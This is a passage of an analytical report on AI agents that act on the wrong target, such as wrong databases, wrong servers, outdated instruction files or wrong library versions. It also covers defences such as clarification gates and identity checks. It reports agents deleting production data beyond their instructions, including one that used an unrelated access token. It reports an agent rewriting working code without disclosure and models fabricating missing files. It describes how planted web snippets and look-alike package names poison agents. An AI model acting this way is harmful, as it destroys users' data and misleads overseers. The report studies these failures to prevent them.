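The experiment didn't test this arithmetic. The gate was a set of prompts telling the models to compare the candidates and act only with sufficient support. Nobody set values for τ and δ or checked whether a score of 0.9 meant being right nine times out of ten. The results therefore show what happened when the models were given these instructions and allowed to stop. A gate with calibrated scores might do better or worse.

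### What the experiment proves

The error rate of 24 to 26 percent depends partly on a rule of the experiment. On a truly ambiguous task, the only safe response is to ask, and the four methods without a gate told the models to act. A user who says "delete the old launch plan" when there are several old launch plans hasn't said which one to delete, so any deletion counted as an error. These errors were forced, and they don't show what the same models would do if they were free to ask. (With tools filtered by meaning, a few runs did identify the ambiguity anyway.)

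Readers can use the published percentages to calculate how many runs this affected. Each method had 300 runs, of which 25 were truly ambiguous and 275 had a single correct answer.

| | Runs | Direct: right | Direct: wrong | Gate: acted correctly | Gate: stopped to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 275 | 222 | 53 | 95 | 180 |
| Truly ambiguous | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Without the forced errors, the direct method was wrong in 53 of 275 runs, or 19 percent. Forty of those 53 errors came from the eight temporal tasks, which all five models got wrong every time. The models typically moved an internal meeting about the launch when the answer key said the user meant the launch event itself. Since models from three companies all disagreed with the answer key, these requests may be less clear than their writers believed. If the temporal tasks are left out too, the error rate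 falls to 13 in 235, or about 6 percent. So the figure of a quarter comes mostly from tasks where the only right response was to ask and tasks where the answer key may be debatable.

#### The price of the gate

The gate stopped for clarification in 180 of the 275 runs that had a single correct answer and completed the other 95. The direct method was right in 222 of the 275, so the gate stopped at least 127 runs in which the model would have chosen correctly without it.

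Suresh Babu and Indukuri report an over-clarification rate of 0 percent, meaning the gate never asked an unnecessary question, but they measured this only on "unambiguous" tasks, which were at most a quarter of the total. A task with two versions of a document doesn't count as unambiguous, even if the request makes clear which one the user wants. Their conclusion that the gate adds no needless friction to clear requests therefore holds only when a single record fits from the start.

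The gate often asked questions on tasks where the models didn't need help. The name collision, temporal and cross-system tasks account for only 105 runs, so at least 75 of the gate's stops were on kinds of task where the direct method made no errors. With hindsight, asking on every task in the four troublesome conditions and acting on all the others would also have avoided every wrong target, while completing 170 runs instead of 95. A real system wouldn't know the conditions in advance, but the comparison shows how much a gate could improve.

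On tasks with one correct answer, the gate asked at least 127 needless questions to avoid 53 errors, or about 2.4 for each error. Whether this is worth it depends on the action. A question is worthwhile when

chance of a wrong target × harm of the wrong action > cost of asking

If wrongly deleting a customer's account is as bad as interrupting the user 1,000 times, the agent should ask for confirmation whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.1 percent. The threshold rises to 50 percent for opening the wrong ticket, if that mistake is only as bad as two interruptions. An agent that uses one threshold for every tool will ask too often before reading and may still ask too seldom before deleting.

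#### What the tasks leave out

In every task with a correct answer, the intended entity was among the records, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent notices that the right Alex is missing. Models often failed to notice missing entities in entity linking.

The tasks also used vague requests about accurate, well-organised records, and none included a misleading document. An agent with a clear request to update one Miller's account might find another Miller's address in an old email and use it with complete confidence. The gate would help only if it compared the email with the request. Each task involved one decision, while a working agent makes many in a row and can carry an early mistake into later ones. Suresh Babu and Indukuri warn that their figures don't estimate how often agents err in real offices.

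### When the live system passed for the disposable one

Most detailed accounts of real wrong-target actions come from programmers, who give agents powerful tools and tend to write about what went wrong. Targets are also easy to confuse in their work, because software teams usually keep a live system for customers and one or more copies for testing. The copies are meant to resemble the live system closely, but only the copies are safe to delete.

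#### An accurate list of the wrong things

The clearest case happened on February 26, 2026, and the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a website to a cloud setup that already ran his course platform. He managed the setup with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list.

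The error developed in four steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without the list, Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and began creating duplicates.
2. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could use it for comparison.
3. The agent unpacked the old file and replaced the current list with it.
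4. It then decided that the "destroy" command would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. But the list now described the live course platform, so the command deleted that.

This incident meets all three conditions for referent confusion. The task was about the duplicates, the old state file described the live platform, and the agent used the file as if it listed the duplicates. The file was accurate, like the Wisconsin page about Andrew Jackson, and the command worked correctly.

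The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and course results. The command also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the system, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, which left the software unable to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. That mistake explains why the duplicates existed, but by Grigorev's own account, the later switch of state files caused the deletion of the live platform. If the newer file had stayed in place, the same command would probably have removed only the duplicates.

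Grigorev accepts the blame. The agent had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, and he overruled it to save about $5 to $10 a month. He also assumed that "destroy" would remove only the new resources, so he didn't stop the agent when it announced its plan. A person can evidently mistake the referent just as an agent can, especially when the command doesn't specify what it will delete.

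#### A test system that was live

In the PocketOS case, the agent was working on a test system when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, but the volume belonged to the live system. To delete it, the agent used an access token that Crane had created for managing web addresses and that was stored in an unrelated file.

Crane and Railway agree that the agent deleted live data during a task that didn't concern the live database. The reason is less certain. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system and hadn't checked whether the test and live systems shared the volume. If that is true, the deletion was a wrong-target action. But a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened, so Wisp recommends reading the record of an agent's commands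 instead of asking the agent.

The agent made another mistake by deleting anything at all, since nobody had asked it to. Deleting the correct test volume would have done less damage but would still have exceeded its instructions. The case therefore doesn't fully fit the scheme of Suresh Babu and Indukuri, in which the tool is right and only the target is wrong.

Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware, so some reports overstate the lasting damage. Crane wrote his account while PocketOS was relying on a three-month-old backup, and the security company Cyera still described some of the data as permanently lost a month later.

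#### A settings file that pointed elsewhere

An agent can also reach the wrong system without choosing it. Programs often take the address of their database from a settings file, so the same command affects a test database on one computer and a live one on another. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to make a small change to a database's structure and ended up deleting 87 tables because the settings file pointed at the live database.

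Madden, who works for the database software company Prisma, argues that such losses are failures of tools, not agents. He presents the new version of Prisma as the solution, because it marks each database with the version of its structure and won't apply a change planned for a different version. Madden writes that this stops a change from running when the settings file is wrong. But a test database and a live one can have the same structure, and then their marks would match and the change would run on either. An agent that has to avoid the live database needs to know which database it is connected to, which the mark doesn't show.

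#### Two cases on the borderline

Two incidents in 2026 involved an older Prisma command that compares versions of a database's structure. The command needs a second, disposable database, called a shadow database, which it wipes at the start of each run. In both incidents, an agent entered the live database's address in the field for the shadow database.

In the first case, the saved session shows that Wisp's agent had stored the address under the name "PROD", short for "production", and called the database "Prod" in its report. It therefore knew that this was the live database. It misunderstood what the command would do with an address in that field, so this was not mistaken identity in the usual sense. The agent had the address because somebody had left a file with the live system's login details in a temporary working folder.

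In the other case, from July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a temporary one, according to Antipov. The summary on the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page says only that the agent supplied the live address as the disposable database's address. This fits Antipov's description, but it would also be true if the agent knew which database it had and misunderstood the command, as in Wisp's case. The command cleared all 22 tables and started to rebuild them from an outdated plan. Antipov reports that two tables disappeared altogether because the plan didn't include them. Unlike Wisp's agent, this one noticed the damage within minutes and told the developer, who recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

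The distinction matters for prevention. Asking "Is this the live database?" would have helped Grigorev, but Wisp's agent would have answered correctly and continued. The agent lacked the information that the command would erase any database passed to it.

#### Why nobody has a count

Two large collections of agent incidents classify them in ways that make wrong-target actions hard to count. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) searched 7,246 public records and found 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an attacker. They group the cases by type of damage. Deletion is the largest group, with 65 cases, but it includes both a case in which an agent deleted the wrong database and one in which an agent deleted the right database without permission. The study also gives no separate figure for confidential information that went to the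 wrong recipient, which it includes under exposed data.

The totals also need caution. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188. Some incidents may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. A language model first sorted the incidents, and the research team then reviewed the results.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. It selects for deliberate overreach and deception, so it excludes cases where an agent tries to do what the user asked but picks the wrong account.

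Public reports are also a poor sample of these errors, just as lawsuits are a poor sample of false summaries. A company notices a deleted database within minutes, but a note in the wrong customer's file may stay there for years. Errors with emails, calendars and customer records may therefore be more common than the published cases suggest.

### Namesakes planted on purpose

In the cases so far, the confusable entities appeared together by accident. An attacker can also create a namesake and wait for an agent to choose it.

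Attackers can easily exploit this kind of error when an agent installs software. Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, by name, often from public collections to which anyone can contribute. An attacker can publish a harmful package whose name differs from a popular one by a letter or a hyphen. An agent that misspells the name, or copies a misspelling from a web page, then installs the wrong code. The installation succeeds, and the log shows a valid command.

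A variation on this trick exploits the fact that language models sometimes write code that refers to packages that don't exist. This is normally harmless, because the installation fails, which works like a NIL verdict. But if an attacker learns which names models tend to invent and registers one of them, the agent installs the attacker's package. The attacker needs only a plausible name and has no real package to imitate, because the agent never meant one.

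AI models can have the same problem. Developers often share them on public sites under a name that combines an account name with a title. If the owner gives up the account and the site lets someone else take it over, the new owner can publish a different model under the old name. A program that still uses that name may then download the new owner's model, even though the program's code has not changed.

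The gate described above would do little against an invented or reused name. It stops the agent when two candidates match almost equally well, but here only one entry has the exact name, so the match looks perfect. The gate could stop the agent only if the evidence included something besides the name, such as who published the package and when.

#### How readily agents accept a planted name

A related experiment in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measured how easily planted text can put an unfamiliar name into an agent's answer. (This is not the Zhang of the studies on knowledge overshadowing.) The agents run many web searches and then write a report with citations. The researchers asked 176 questions on 11 topics and found that the agents repeatedly relied on the same pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where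 anyone can add text. Such pages made up 17 to 23 percent of the URLs that three open research agents retrieved.

The researchers then altered the search results the agents received, without changing the real web pages. In one example, they added a sentence recommending a restaurant called Sol Azteca to the search snippet for a Reddit discussion of food in Austin, Texas. The restaurant doesn't exist, but the agent's report described it as highly recommended and cited the discussion. When the search returned the altered snippet, 38 to 51 percent of the reports mentioned the planted name, with as few as 13 words added on a single page. When the agents received whole Reddit discussions, in which the planted text made up no more than 4 percent of the words, the figure was still 30 to 53 percent.

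In a further test with 460 risky questions about dietary supplements, altering one page led the agents to recommend a made-up compound in about 10 percent of their reports. This is lower than the other figures, but a reader might ingest what the report recommends.

These are not rates of referent confusion, because the products were invented and the agents didn't mistake them for real ones with similar names. A fake product with a real product's name could be more persuasive, because an agent might credit it with the real product's reputation, or less successful, because a search for the name would also return pages about the real product. The experiment measured only recommendations, and an agent might or might not check further before installing or buying something.

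#### Defences

Blocking every publicly editable page stopped this attack but made the reports worse, since many useful answers come from such pages. Simple methods for detecting unusual text weren't reliable in either the search results or the finished reports. The planted sentences were short and resembled ordinary recommendations.

Software packages are easier to protect because their identity doesn't have to depend on their name. A project can record a fingerprint of each package, a short code calculated from its contents. If a different package later appears under the same name, its fingerprint won't match, and the installation stops. The same method works for AI models if a program requests one exact version instead of whatever currently has that name. A company can also let its agents install only packages from a vetted list.

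A fingerprint ensures that later installs use the same code as the first, but not that the first choice was correct. If an agent installs a look-alike on the first day, the project will record the look-alike's fingerprint and keep installing the same harmful code. Checking that a package exists doesn't help with an invented name either, because the attacker has published a package under that name. Before an agent installs a package that is new to the project, somebody has to confirm the publisher from a source other than the agent's suggestion.

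## What happens when an agent follows instructions written for another system?

An agent working on the right system can still do damage by following instructions written for another. In one experiment, coding agents followed an outdated instruction file instead of the current code in about nine out of ten choices, and one agent sometimes rewrote working code to match the file. Agents often recover when a wrong instruction causes an error, but they have no reason to stop when a command succeeds on the wrong system.

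### A correct guide for the wrong server

As an invented example, suppose a company runs two servers called invoice-web and invoice-worker. The maintenance guide for invoice-web gives four steps for a full disk:

1. Stop the invoice program.
2. Delete everything in the folder named "pending".
3. Start the program again.
4. Confirm that the disk has free space.

An engineer asks an agent to fix the full disk on invoice-worker. The agent's search returns the guide for invoice-web, which says to empty a folder of preview images that the program can recreate. On invoice-worker, a folder with the same name holds invoices that customers haven't received yet. The agent follows the guide and deletes them. Every command succeeds, and the final check passes because the disk has free space again.

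The agent acted on the server the engineer named, so a gate that only checks which server the user means, like the one Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested, might not have stopped it.

A factual sentence usually names its subject, as in "invoice-web has a 50-gigabyte disk", but the instruction "Delete everything in the folder" doesn't name a server. Whether it is safe depends on what the folder contains, which operating system and program version the server runs, and whether the reader has permission to stop the program. The author left these conditions out because every expected reader knew them. A human engineer who opened the folder and found invoices would probably stop. An agent might also look, but the guide doesn't include an instruction to check.

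Large differences between systems can prevent harm. For example, a Linux command that doesn't exist on Windows fails. The danger is greater when two systems are similar enough for every command to run on both.

### Skills that fit the topic but not the task

Programmers often package guides as skills, which are folders of reusable instructions that an agent loads when they seem relevant to its task. The agent judges relevance partly from a skill's name and description, so it can load a skill that seems to fit the task but is based on wrong assumptions about it.

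In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (August 2026), Dong, Gao and colleagues reported how often different kinds of mismatch led to failure. They used two automatically graded benchmarks, one with 84 tasks from many fields and one with 490 programming tasks. They supplemented the benchmarks' own skills with up to five similar ones from each of two public sharing sites. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 then attempted the same tasks with different skills and with none, with everything else unchanged.

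A failure counted as caused by a skill when the run that used the skill failed and a comparison run on the same task passed. Removing duplicates and unclear cases reduced the 315 candidates to 125 failures.

| What went wrong | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability mismatch: the skill didn't suit the task | 2 | 1.6% |
| Environment mismatch: the skill led the agent to work or test in a different software environment from the one used for grading | 13 | 10.4% |
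| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 | 19.2% |
| The agent got a required part wrong, left it out or ran out of time | 86 | 68.8% |

One environment mismatch involved two copies of the same software. The task was to add a file to a repository, the folder that holds a project's code. This one contained an old version of openpyxl, a Python library for Excel files. The failure developed in four steps:

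1. The agent found that the old version didn't work in the current environment.
2. It installed a modern version elsewhere and removed the repository from the places where Python looks for code.
3. It tested its work with the modern version.
4. The grading software used the version in the repository, and the work failed.

In the comparison run, the agent updated an outdated line in the repository's own copy of openpyxl and passed. The tests in the failed run checked a different copy from the one in the task, so they couldn't show whether the work was right.

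In one example of applicability mismatch, an agent had a skill for building applications that search documents, but its task was to maintain LangChain, a library that programmers use to build such applications. Because of the skill, the agent treated the example files that the task required as out of scope and didn't create them.

The 1.6 percent figure is a share of the failures found, so it doesn't show that agents rarely use guides for the wrong system. Dong and colleagues also made unsuitable skills rare by adding only skills whose descriptions closely matched the original ones, and the agent could decline to load them. A company's search engine might return another server's guide much more often.

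The larger categories also include broader errors of scope. Agents often treated a skill's examples and default settings as requirements of the task, or saved files where similar projects keep them instead of where the task specified. The evidence that the skill caused the failure is strongest in the 38 cases where the agent succeeded without one. In the other 87, the comparison run used a different skill, so the agent might also have failed without any skill.

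### Instructions for an earlier version of the project

Coding agents usually read a project's instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of every session. If the code changes and the file doesn't, the agent may apply rules written for an earlier version of the project to the current one, which is referent confusion between two versions of the same project.

Instruction files can become outdated even in well-maintained projects. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) describe a case at the database company Supabase, which had moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages. For 13 days afterwards, a skill file still listed the dashboard's version as React 18 and contained an instruction for agents to skip React 19 patterns.

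To measure the effect, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently used one convention and the instruction file specified another. For example, the code might record messages with Python's logging tool while the file specified the simpler print command. An agent had to add a feature to each project, which involved four or five such choices. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol.

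Each agent attempted every project four times. For two of those attempts, the user's own instruction file included an extra sentence with instructions to follow the existing code wherever the code conflicted with the documentation, and to report each conflict. This gave 160 runs with the sentence and 160 without.

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
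|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the current code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1 percent of all choices matched the outdated file. Claude Code nearly always noticed the conflict and usually followed the file anyway, though it did so less than half the time for choices about money and configuration. When Codex CLI rewrote existing code, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. In one project, it replaced a component that the original tests needed, so the tests could no longer run.

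Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The software presents the instruction file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output as a defence against prompt injection, so an outdated rule in the file also takes priority over the code.

The experiment's results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The extra sentence told the agents what to do, so it could have worked regardless of what caused their original preference. A more direct test would deliver the same outdated file as tool output and measure whether agents still followed it.

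The sentence could also do harm in other projects. A team that has just decided to replace print with logging might update the file first, and agents given the sentence would then keep using print. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was out of date. When an agent can't tell which source is newer, it is reasonable to follow the file and report the conflict, as Claude Code did. Rewriting working code without mentioning it is much harder to defend.

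#### Is an outdated file worse than none?

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) found the same preference in an earlier experiment. Agents given a written coding standard that contradicted the project's code followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when it was plainly worse. One such standard required decimal fractions instead of whole cents for money, which can cause rounding errors.

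Mohammadi and colleagues then compared three conditions, with ten trials each. With a correct standard, agents wrote everything in the better form. With no standard, they did so 33 percent of the time, by imitating the existing code. With an outdated standard, they never did. The researchers conclude that deleting an outdated file is better than keeping it.

That advice is sound for a file whose rules are mostly wrong, like the one in the experiment, but most real files probably aren't that bad. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched the instruction files of 356 repositories for references to code that no longer existed. They found at least one in 23.0 percent of the repositories, but only 1.27 percent of the references were outdated. These figures are rough, since only 32 of 50 flagged references turned out to be outdated when inspected,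 and the method missed references that developers added after first creating the file. Still, correcting a bad line usually makes more sense than deleting a file that is mostly right.

#### Agents don't follow every instruction

Agents in real projects follow instructions less reliably than these experiments suggest. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction files with the changes that agents made in 268 repositories. Of the 2,053 instructions that could be checked, agents always followed 54.4 percent and never followed 37.3 percent. These figures are imprecise because half of the instructions applied to three or fewer sets of changes, and only 67 of the 94 checking scripts inspected tested the instruction correctly.

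The difference may arise because Xu and Wu's files contained a few rules that directly affected the task, while real files are longer and cover many subjects. An agent that follows instructions inconsistently still has little protection from wrong ones. It may also ignore a warning such as "use this guide only on invoice-web", because the warning is itself an instruction.

### Which part of a project do the instructions cover?

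An up-to-date instruction can still apply to only one part of a project. The code for a website and the code for a mobile app may be in the same repository but need different tests.

*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, November 2026) examined 3,387 instruction files from 1,000 repositories. Among the more popular repositories with any instruction files, 42 percent had files for more than one coding tool. The study also compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic, each pair taken from files for two different tools in the same repository. In 193 pairs (50 percent), the sections applied to different folders or components. In 186 they had the same scope, and in 7 the scope was unclear.

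In 62 pairs, or 16.1 percent, an agent would behave differently depending on which section it followed. For example, Dawarich, a location-history application, has one file with instructions to check JavaScript formatting with the program Prettier and another that requires a different program, Biome. Shanto and colleagues found no pair whose sections were impossible to follow together. Some of the 62 differences may be correct, since two components can need different tools, but the figures don't separate these from outdated rules. The 50 percent with different scopes is a share of matched sections in repositories with several kinds of file, not of all instruction files.

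Where developers put an instruction can hide its scope. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) uses the term "skill leakage" for placing rarely needed instructions in a file that the agent always loads. The paper's main objections are that the extra text adds cost and distracts from more important rules. But the practice also makes it easier for the agent to apply a special procedure to an ordinary case, because a separate skill would normally include a description of when to use it.

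Agents that remember instructions between sessions can carry them into other projects. *MemoSync* (2026), a system for managing these memories, lets developers extend an instruction from one session to the whole project, or limit an instruction carried over from another project to the current session.

### Code for another version of a library

Search can return a manual for the wrong release of a program, as in the Node.js example from Huwiler and colleagues. If an agent then writes code from that manual, it may use a function that is missing from the installed release or works differently in it.

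Several benchmarks test whether models can write code for a particular version of a library. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) has 328 Python problems, each tied to one library version. *LibEvoBench* (2026) is a larger collection built from public projects that specify exact library versions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) supplies documentation for functions that have changed since the model's training and tests whether the model follows it or relies on outdated memory. That is nearly the reverse of referent confusion, because the model's memory, rather than the document, is about the wrong version.

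Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, ran the same 316 tasks with older and newer versions of the libraries involved. The table shows what percentage of a model's first attempts passed the tests.

| Libraries | What the model received besides the task | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | Nothing | 34.8 | 36.8 | 41.4 |
| Older | Nothing | 24.7 | 26.7 | 31.5 |
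| Older | Library's name and version | 26.5 | 28.6 | 35.3 |
| Older | Documentation for that version | 25.3 | 30.8 | 35.6 |
| Older | Relevant code from the installed library | 29.4 | 33.0 | 37.7 |

All three models did about 10 percentage points worse with the older libraries, probably because they had learned mostly from code for newer ones. Telling them the version improved their results by only 2 to 4 points, so a model told which version to use can still write code for a different one. Giving them the library's own code helped more than giving them its documentation.

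None of these conditions includes a manual for the wrong version, so the results don't show how often such a manual would mislead a model. If Xu and Wu's explanation is right, that may depend on how the manual is supplied, because a rule copied into the instruction file would influence the model more than the same rule in a search result.

### When can an agent recover?

Flawed instructions often do no harm. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports 1,182 confirmed inconsistencies across 575 skills. About two thirds of the skills had at least one. One skill, for example, named version 6 of a charting library in one place and version 7.9.0 in another. Among the skills from GitHub, more than a third of the inconsistencies involved something outside the skill, such as a wrong assumption about the software environment.

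Fan and colleagues then built 49 tasks around real flaws and had three models attempt each task three times with the original skill and three times with a repaired version, for a total of 441 pairs of runs.

| Result with the flawed skill | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered the flaw but still passed the relevant checks | 40 | 33 | 82 | 155 |
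| Followed the flaw and failed | 44 | 35 | 18 | 97 |
| Failed with both the flawed and the repaired skill | 40 | 43 | 20 | 103 |
| Didn't use the flawed part, or it had no effect | 23 | 36 | 27 | 86 |

Across the three models combined, agents recovered from flaws more often than they failed by following them, but only one model showed this pattern on its own. The researchers also designed the tasks to expose agents to the flaws, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use. The number of errors in a company's guides is therefore a poor estimate of how much damage its agents will do.

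These results are less reassuring about guides written for another system. The flaws usually left evidence within the skill or its environment, such as two incompatible statements. When the documentation and the code contradicted each other, agents recovered in 13 of 18 cases. They did worse when the documentation promised a feature that the code lacked, a flaw that accounted for 41 of the 97 failures. The guide for invoice-web is complete and consistent, so the problem appears only when somebody compares it with invoice-worker.

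#### Errors help if the agent blames the instructions

An agent has the best chance of recovering when its mistake causes a visible error. In an example from Le-Anh and colleagues, a model called a function with an argument named "base_url", but the installed version used the name "baseurl", so Python stopped with an error. An agent that runs the code can look up the correct name and try again without losing anything.

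The agent also has to interpret the error correctly. In the openpyxl case, it found that the repository's version didn't work and tested with another version instead. An agent following the wrong server's guide could make a similar mistake. If the guide mentions a folder that doesn't exist, the agent might assume somebody deleted it and recreate it, when the folder is missing because the guide is for another server.

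Models differ widely in how they respond to such signs. When Mohammadi and colleagues removed every fact that a task required, Claude Opus reported that it couldn't continue in all eight trials. GPT-5 in Codex CLI produced a confident wrong result in all eight of its trials. Claude Haiku made up the missing file in three of its eight trials.

#### Success can hide the mistake

If a wrong instruction causes no error, the agent needs another way to detect the mistake. In programming, tests can reveal it if they cover the right system and the agent hasn't changed them to fit its mistake. Xu and Wu restored each project's original tests before judging the result, which exposed the damage in 17 of Codex CLI's 20 rewrites.

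Agents may not look for a mismatch on their own. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) studied records of real programming sessions and found no case of an agent explicitly checking code against documentation. Claude Code did report conflicts between the two in Xu and Wu's experiment, perhaps because the small projects made them easy to spot.

Maintenance work often has no equivalent of a test suite. On invoice-worker, the commands succeed and the disk has free space, so the agent would reasonably report that the problem is solved. People might not notice the loss until customers ask for their invoices.

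An agent may notice its mistake too late. Fan and colleagues found that in runs where the agent recovered, it first spent an average of 12 turns on the wrong path. This did no damage because each run took place in an isolated copy of the software. But on invoice-worker, the second step deletes the invoices, and only a backup can restore them.

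## How can a system detect the mismatch before it answers or acts?

The most direct check is to compare identifying details, such as a registration number or a date of birth, in the question and the document. Language models do this well when both include them. Two other common checks are whether the documents contain an answer and whether repeated attempts produce the same one, but a page about a namesake can pass both. Before acting, an agent can also inspect the target of the action or ask the user, but researchers have tested few of these precautions on real namesakes.

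| Moment | Check | Tested on true namesakes? |
|---|---|---|
| On reading | Compare identifying details | Yes, on sanctions records |
| Before answering | Judge whether the documents suffice | No |
| | Compare repeated answers | No, though one study includes confusion between neighbouring temples |
| Before acting | Require one clearly best candidate | Yes, in Suresh Babu and Indukuri's simulated office |
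| | Use unique identifiers, inspect the live system, try a dry run | No, only plausible |
| | Turn written instructions into enforced checks | No |
| When unsure | Ask the user | Partly: one test includes shared names but has no separate result for them |

### Comparing identities on reading

If two people have exactly the same name, better name-matching software can't separate them, because the difference lies outside the name, as *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) argues about historical figures of the Mongol world. The check therefore needs other details:

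1. List what the question, the conversation and the user's records reveal about the entity, such as full name, dates, place and registration number. For software, the version matters most, and for a contract, the parties and the date.
2. Extract the same details from the document. A chunk may lack them, so the system should use the whole document or a summary added to the chunk.
3. Mark each detail as a match, a contradiction or missing.
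4. Reject the document if a reliable detail contradicts, and accept it if a unique detail matches. Otherwise, look for more evidence.

As an invented example, suppose a user asks whether Daniel Reyes, a physiotherapist at a clinic in Bristol, has ever faced disciplinary action. The clinic's website lists his registration number. A search returns a tribunal's notice that it suspended a Daniel J. Reyes.

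| Detail | The man in the question | The man in the notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Daniel Reyes | Daniel J. Reyes | Match, since a missing initial is no contradiction |
| Profession | Physiotherapist | Physiotherapist | Match |
| City | Bristol, 2026 | Leeds, 2016 | Different, but people move |
| Date of birth | Unknown | 4 May 1979 | Missing |
| Registration number | PH20417 | PH31852 | Contradiction |

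If physiotherapists keep one number for life, the last row settles the matter, and the system should discard the notice.

Now suppose the notice has no registration number. Only a name and a profession suggest that this is the same man, though nothing contradicts it. In Fellegi and Sunter's record-matching method, a missing field leaves the odds unchanged. The system could search for where the Bristol man worked in 2016. If that fails, it should either report that it can't tell whether the notice concerns him or leave the notice out.

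#### How well does the comparison work?

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested such comparisons on real records. OpenSanctions combines sanctions lists and similar registers from 293 sources, and its analysts decide which records describe the same person or company. Two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons are both called Khalid Mehmood. They have different national identity numbers and fathers, but OpenSanctions' rule-based software gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

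The language models received two records and instructions to look for conflicts instead of similarities, treat missing fields as normal, and judge the records to be the same unless they found an explicit conflict. The error rates below are derived from the published results.

| Method | Different entities judged the same | Same entity judged different |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based software | 62% | 0.5% |
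| GPT-5 Nano | 29% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 7.9% |

The rule-based software does so badly in the first column partly because OpenSanctions set it to catch every possible match and left analysts to reject the false ones. The pairs of different entities were also hard cases. An earlier filter had kept only pairs with something in common, such as a name or an identifier, so many were namesakes. The second column is probably too favourable, because a third of all pairs came from automatic merges and were always true matches.

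The models sometimes missed matches between names in different alphabets. They also treated small data-entry errors, such as a date off by one day, as proof that two records described different people.

The instruction to assume a match suited this test because 77 percent of the pairs were true matches, but it is a bigger concern for an assistant. In a web search for a common name, most pages may be about other people, and a page with few details would rarely reveal a conflict. A system with this default would attach the notice without a registration number to the Bristol physiotherapist. The models had to answer "positive" or "negative", so the test doesn't show whether they can recognise when there is too little evidence to decide.

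### Do the documents contain enough to answer?

A system can also judge whether the documents suffice before the model answers. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, defined documents as sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in them. This check doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it can run on live questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

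The definition works well for some ambiguous names. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. If the question is what sport Mia plays, and the documents describe two Mias, a basketball player from New York and a volleyball player from California, the documents are sufficient because they answer the question for either Mia.

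Joren and colleagues note that documents can meet the definition of sufficient even when the expected answer concerns somebody else with the same name. The tribunal notice would therefore count as sufficient for "Has Daniel Reyes ever been disciplined?" A plausible fix is to include identifying details in the question given to the judge, as in "Has the Daniel Reyes with registration number PH20417 ever been disciplined?" The notice would then be insufficient because it doesn't give a registration number.

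Declining whenever the documents are insufficient would also lose many correct answers. Depending on the model and test, 35 to 62 percent of answers were correct even with insufficient documents, often because the model could produce the fact without them. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the verdict on sufficiency with the model's confidence. Among the answers the system still gave, this raised the share of correct ones by up to 10 percent, though it made no difference in one test.

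#### Later results

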